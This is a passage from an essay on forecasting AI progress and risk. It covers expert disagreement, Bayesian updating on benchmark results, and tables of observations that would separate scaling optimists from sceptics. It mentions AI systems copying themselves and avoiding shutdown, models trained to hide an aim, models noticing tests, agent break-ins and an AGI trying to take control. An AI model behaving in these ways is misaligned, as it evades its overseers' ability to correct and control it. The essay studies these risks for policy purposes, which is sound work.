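The Forecasting Research Institute has looked for such tests more systematically. 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* describes a project in which the institute brought together people who were worried about AI and people who were not. After weeks of discussion, the worried group still gave about a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptics about 0.1%. The participants also looked for cruxes, short-term questions whose answers would change their estimates. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown. Even so, they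 expected the answers by 2030 to close only a small part of the gap. Much of their disagreement was about how the world usually works, including how quickly it changes and how well people respond to danger.

In November 2025, "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology" published a joint statement in the magazine *Asterisk* on where they agree. Both sides expected models to saturate most existing benchmarks soon, but thought they might still fail at everyday tasks. Both also thought that AI would remain a normal technology until much stronger AGI existed, and that such an AGI would not be a normal technology if it came soon. They wanted governments to be able to notice a sudden acceleration inside a company.

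The way to weigh new evidence is to ask how likely each side thought it was. Odds change according to

new odds = old odds × (probability if scaling is enough)/(probability if it isn't)

Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that scaling is enough. You also think models have a 60% chance of designing useful AI evaluations by the end of 2027 if it is, and a 20% chance if it isn't. If they succeed, your probability that scaling is enough rises to 75%, because success was three times as likely in that case. If they fail, it falls to 33%, because failure was half as likely in that case.

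Now suppose both sides gave a 90% chance that models would saturate a certain mathematics test. If models do, you multiply your odds by 90/90 and stay at 50%, however impressive the result is. So the recent run of saturated benchmarks should hardly move anyone from one side of the joint statement to the other, though it should change the views of people who said that models would not reach that level.

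This also applies to Marcus's view, reported by Voss, that Astra's record score on the Epoch index continues the existing curve rather than breaking from it. He is right, but people who believe in scaling expected the curve to continue.

### Observations about scaling

The next table lists results that believers and sceptics should predict differently. The exact thresholds are a matter of judgment, but both sides need to accept them before the results come in.

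| Observation | Would count for scaling | Would count against | Visible by | In time to act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-hour software tasks at 80% reliability | Models manage them by mid-2027 | They still can't at the end of 2028 | 2028 | Yes |
| Research that needs judgment, such as designing evaluations | Experts accept most of it | Experts reject nearly all of it while scores on checkable tasks keep rising | End of 2027 | Probably |
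| New freelance projects, done from start to finish | Clients accept more than half | Clients accept fewer than one in five | End of 2028 | Probably |
| Learning a job over several months | Models do it with the methods of 2026 | Developers need a new mechanism, or find none | 2030 | Yes |
| AI research without human direction | AI chooses and completes most projects, and progress speeds up again | People still make nearly all the important choices | March 2028 | Barely |

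The observation in the first row could come very soon. Getting from 3.1 hours to eight takes about 1.4 doublings, or less than six months at a doubling time of four months. The institute's median expert expected it by 2030 and the median superforecaster by 2028. An early success would surprise both groups, but the evidence would still be about software.

The second row is more informative because the case for scaling is weakest on judgment. In the fourth row, finding a new mechanism that works would count only against the narrow reading.

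The date in the last row is OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher. Sarma and colleagues say the assumptions behind longer timelines would need revision if, for example, AI substantially automated more than half of AI research. Waiting for that result is risky, because governments might then have only months to respond, and the company that achieved it could keep it secret. Governments would do better to require companies to report AI's share of the research as it grows.

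### Observations about harm and regret

| Observation | Would suggest harm, or regret over weak rules | Would suggest safety, or regret over strict rules | Visible by | In time to act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious rule-breaking by successive models in the same realistic tests | It rises with capability | It falls at least tenfold with each generation | End of 2027 | Yes |
| Blind audits of models that researchers have trained to hide an aim | Auditors miss many | Auditors find nearly all | End of 2027 | Yes |
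| A laboratory trial with about 500 novices and current models | AI at least doubles the success rate | The trial rules out a doubling | End of 2027 | Yes, for models not yet public |
| The next serious break-in by AI agents | The company takes weeks to notice or hides it | It stops the agents within hours | Any time | For later systems |
| Companies under strict and mild rules | Strict rules prevent incidents at little cost | Strict rules cause long delays and prevent nothing | 2029 | Partly |
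| An AGI that could take control | It tries to | It behaves well for years | After AGI | No |

The first two rows are best read together. A low rate of rule-breaking is reassuring only if models can't tell they're being tested, and the audits measure whether hidden aims would come to light. Researchers can check an audit's result because they planted the aim themselves. Auditors who find planted aims might still miss one that arose by accident and looks different.

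Governments can pay for the novice trial now, and it would take a few months. To compare rules, they need companies everywhere to report incidents in the same way. Otherwise places with strict rules will seem more dangerous just because companies there have to report more.

Rules also affect the forecasts. The AI Futures Project assumes that AI development continues at full speed, and Marcus Williams assumes no regulation or coordinated slowdown. If governments impose a long pause, nobody will find out whether either forecast was right. Sarma and colleagues therefore want forecasters to say how their estimates would change under different policies. The institute has begun to ask about policy, and its median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. It would be more useful to ask how much such a restriction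 would reduce the chance of a catastrophe and how long it would delay the benefits.
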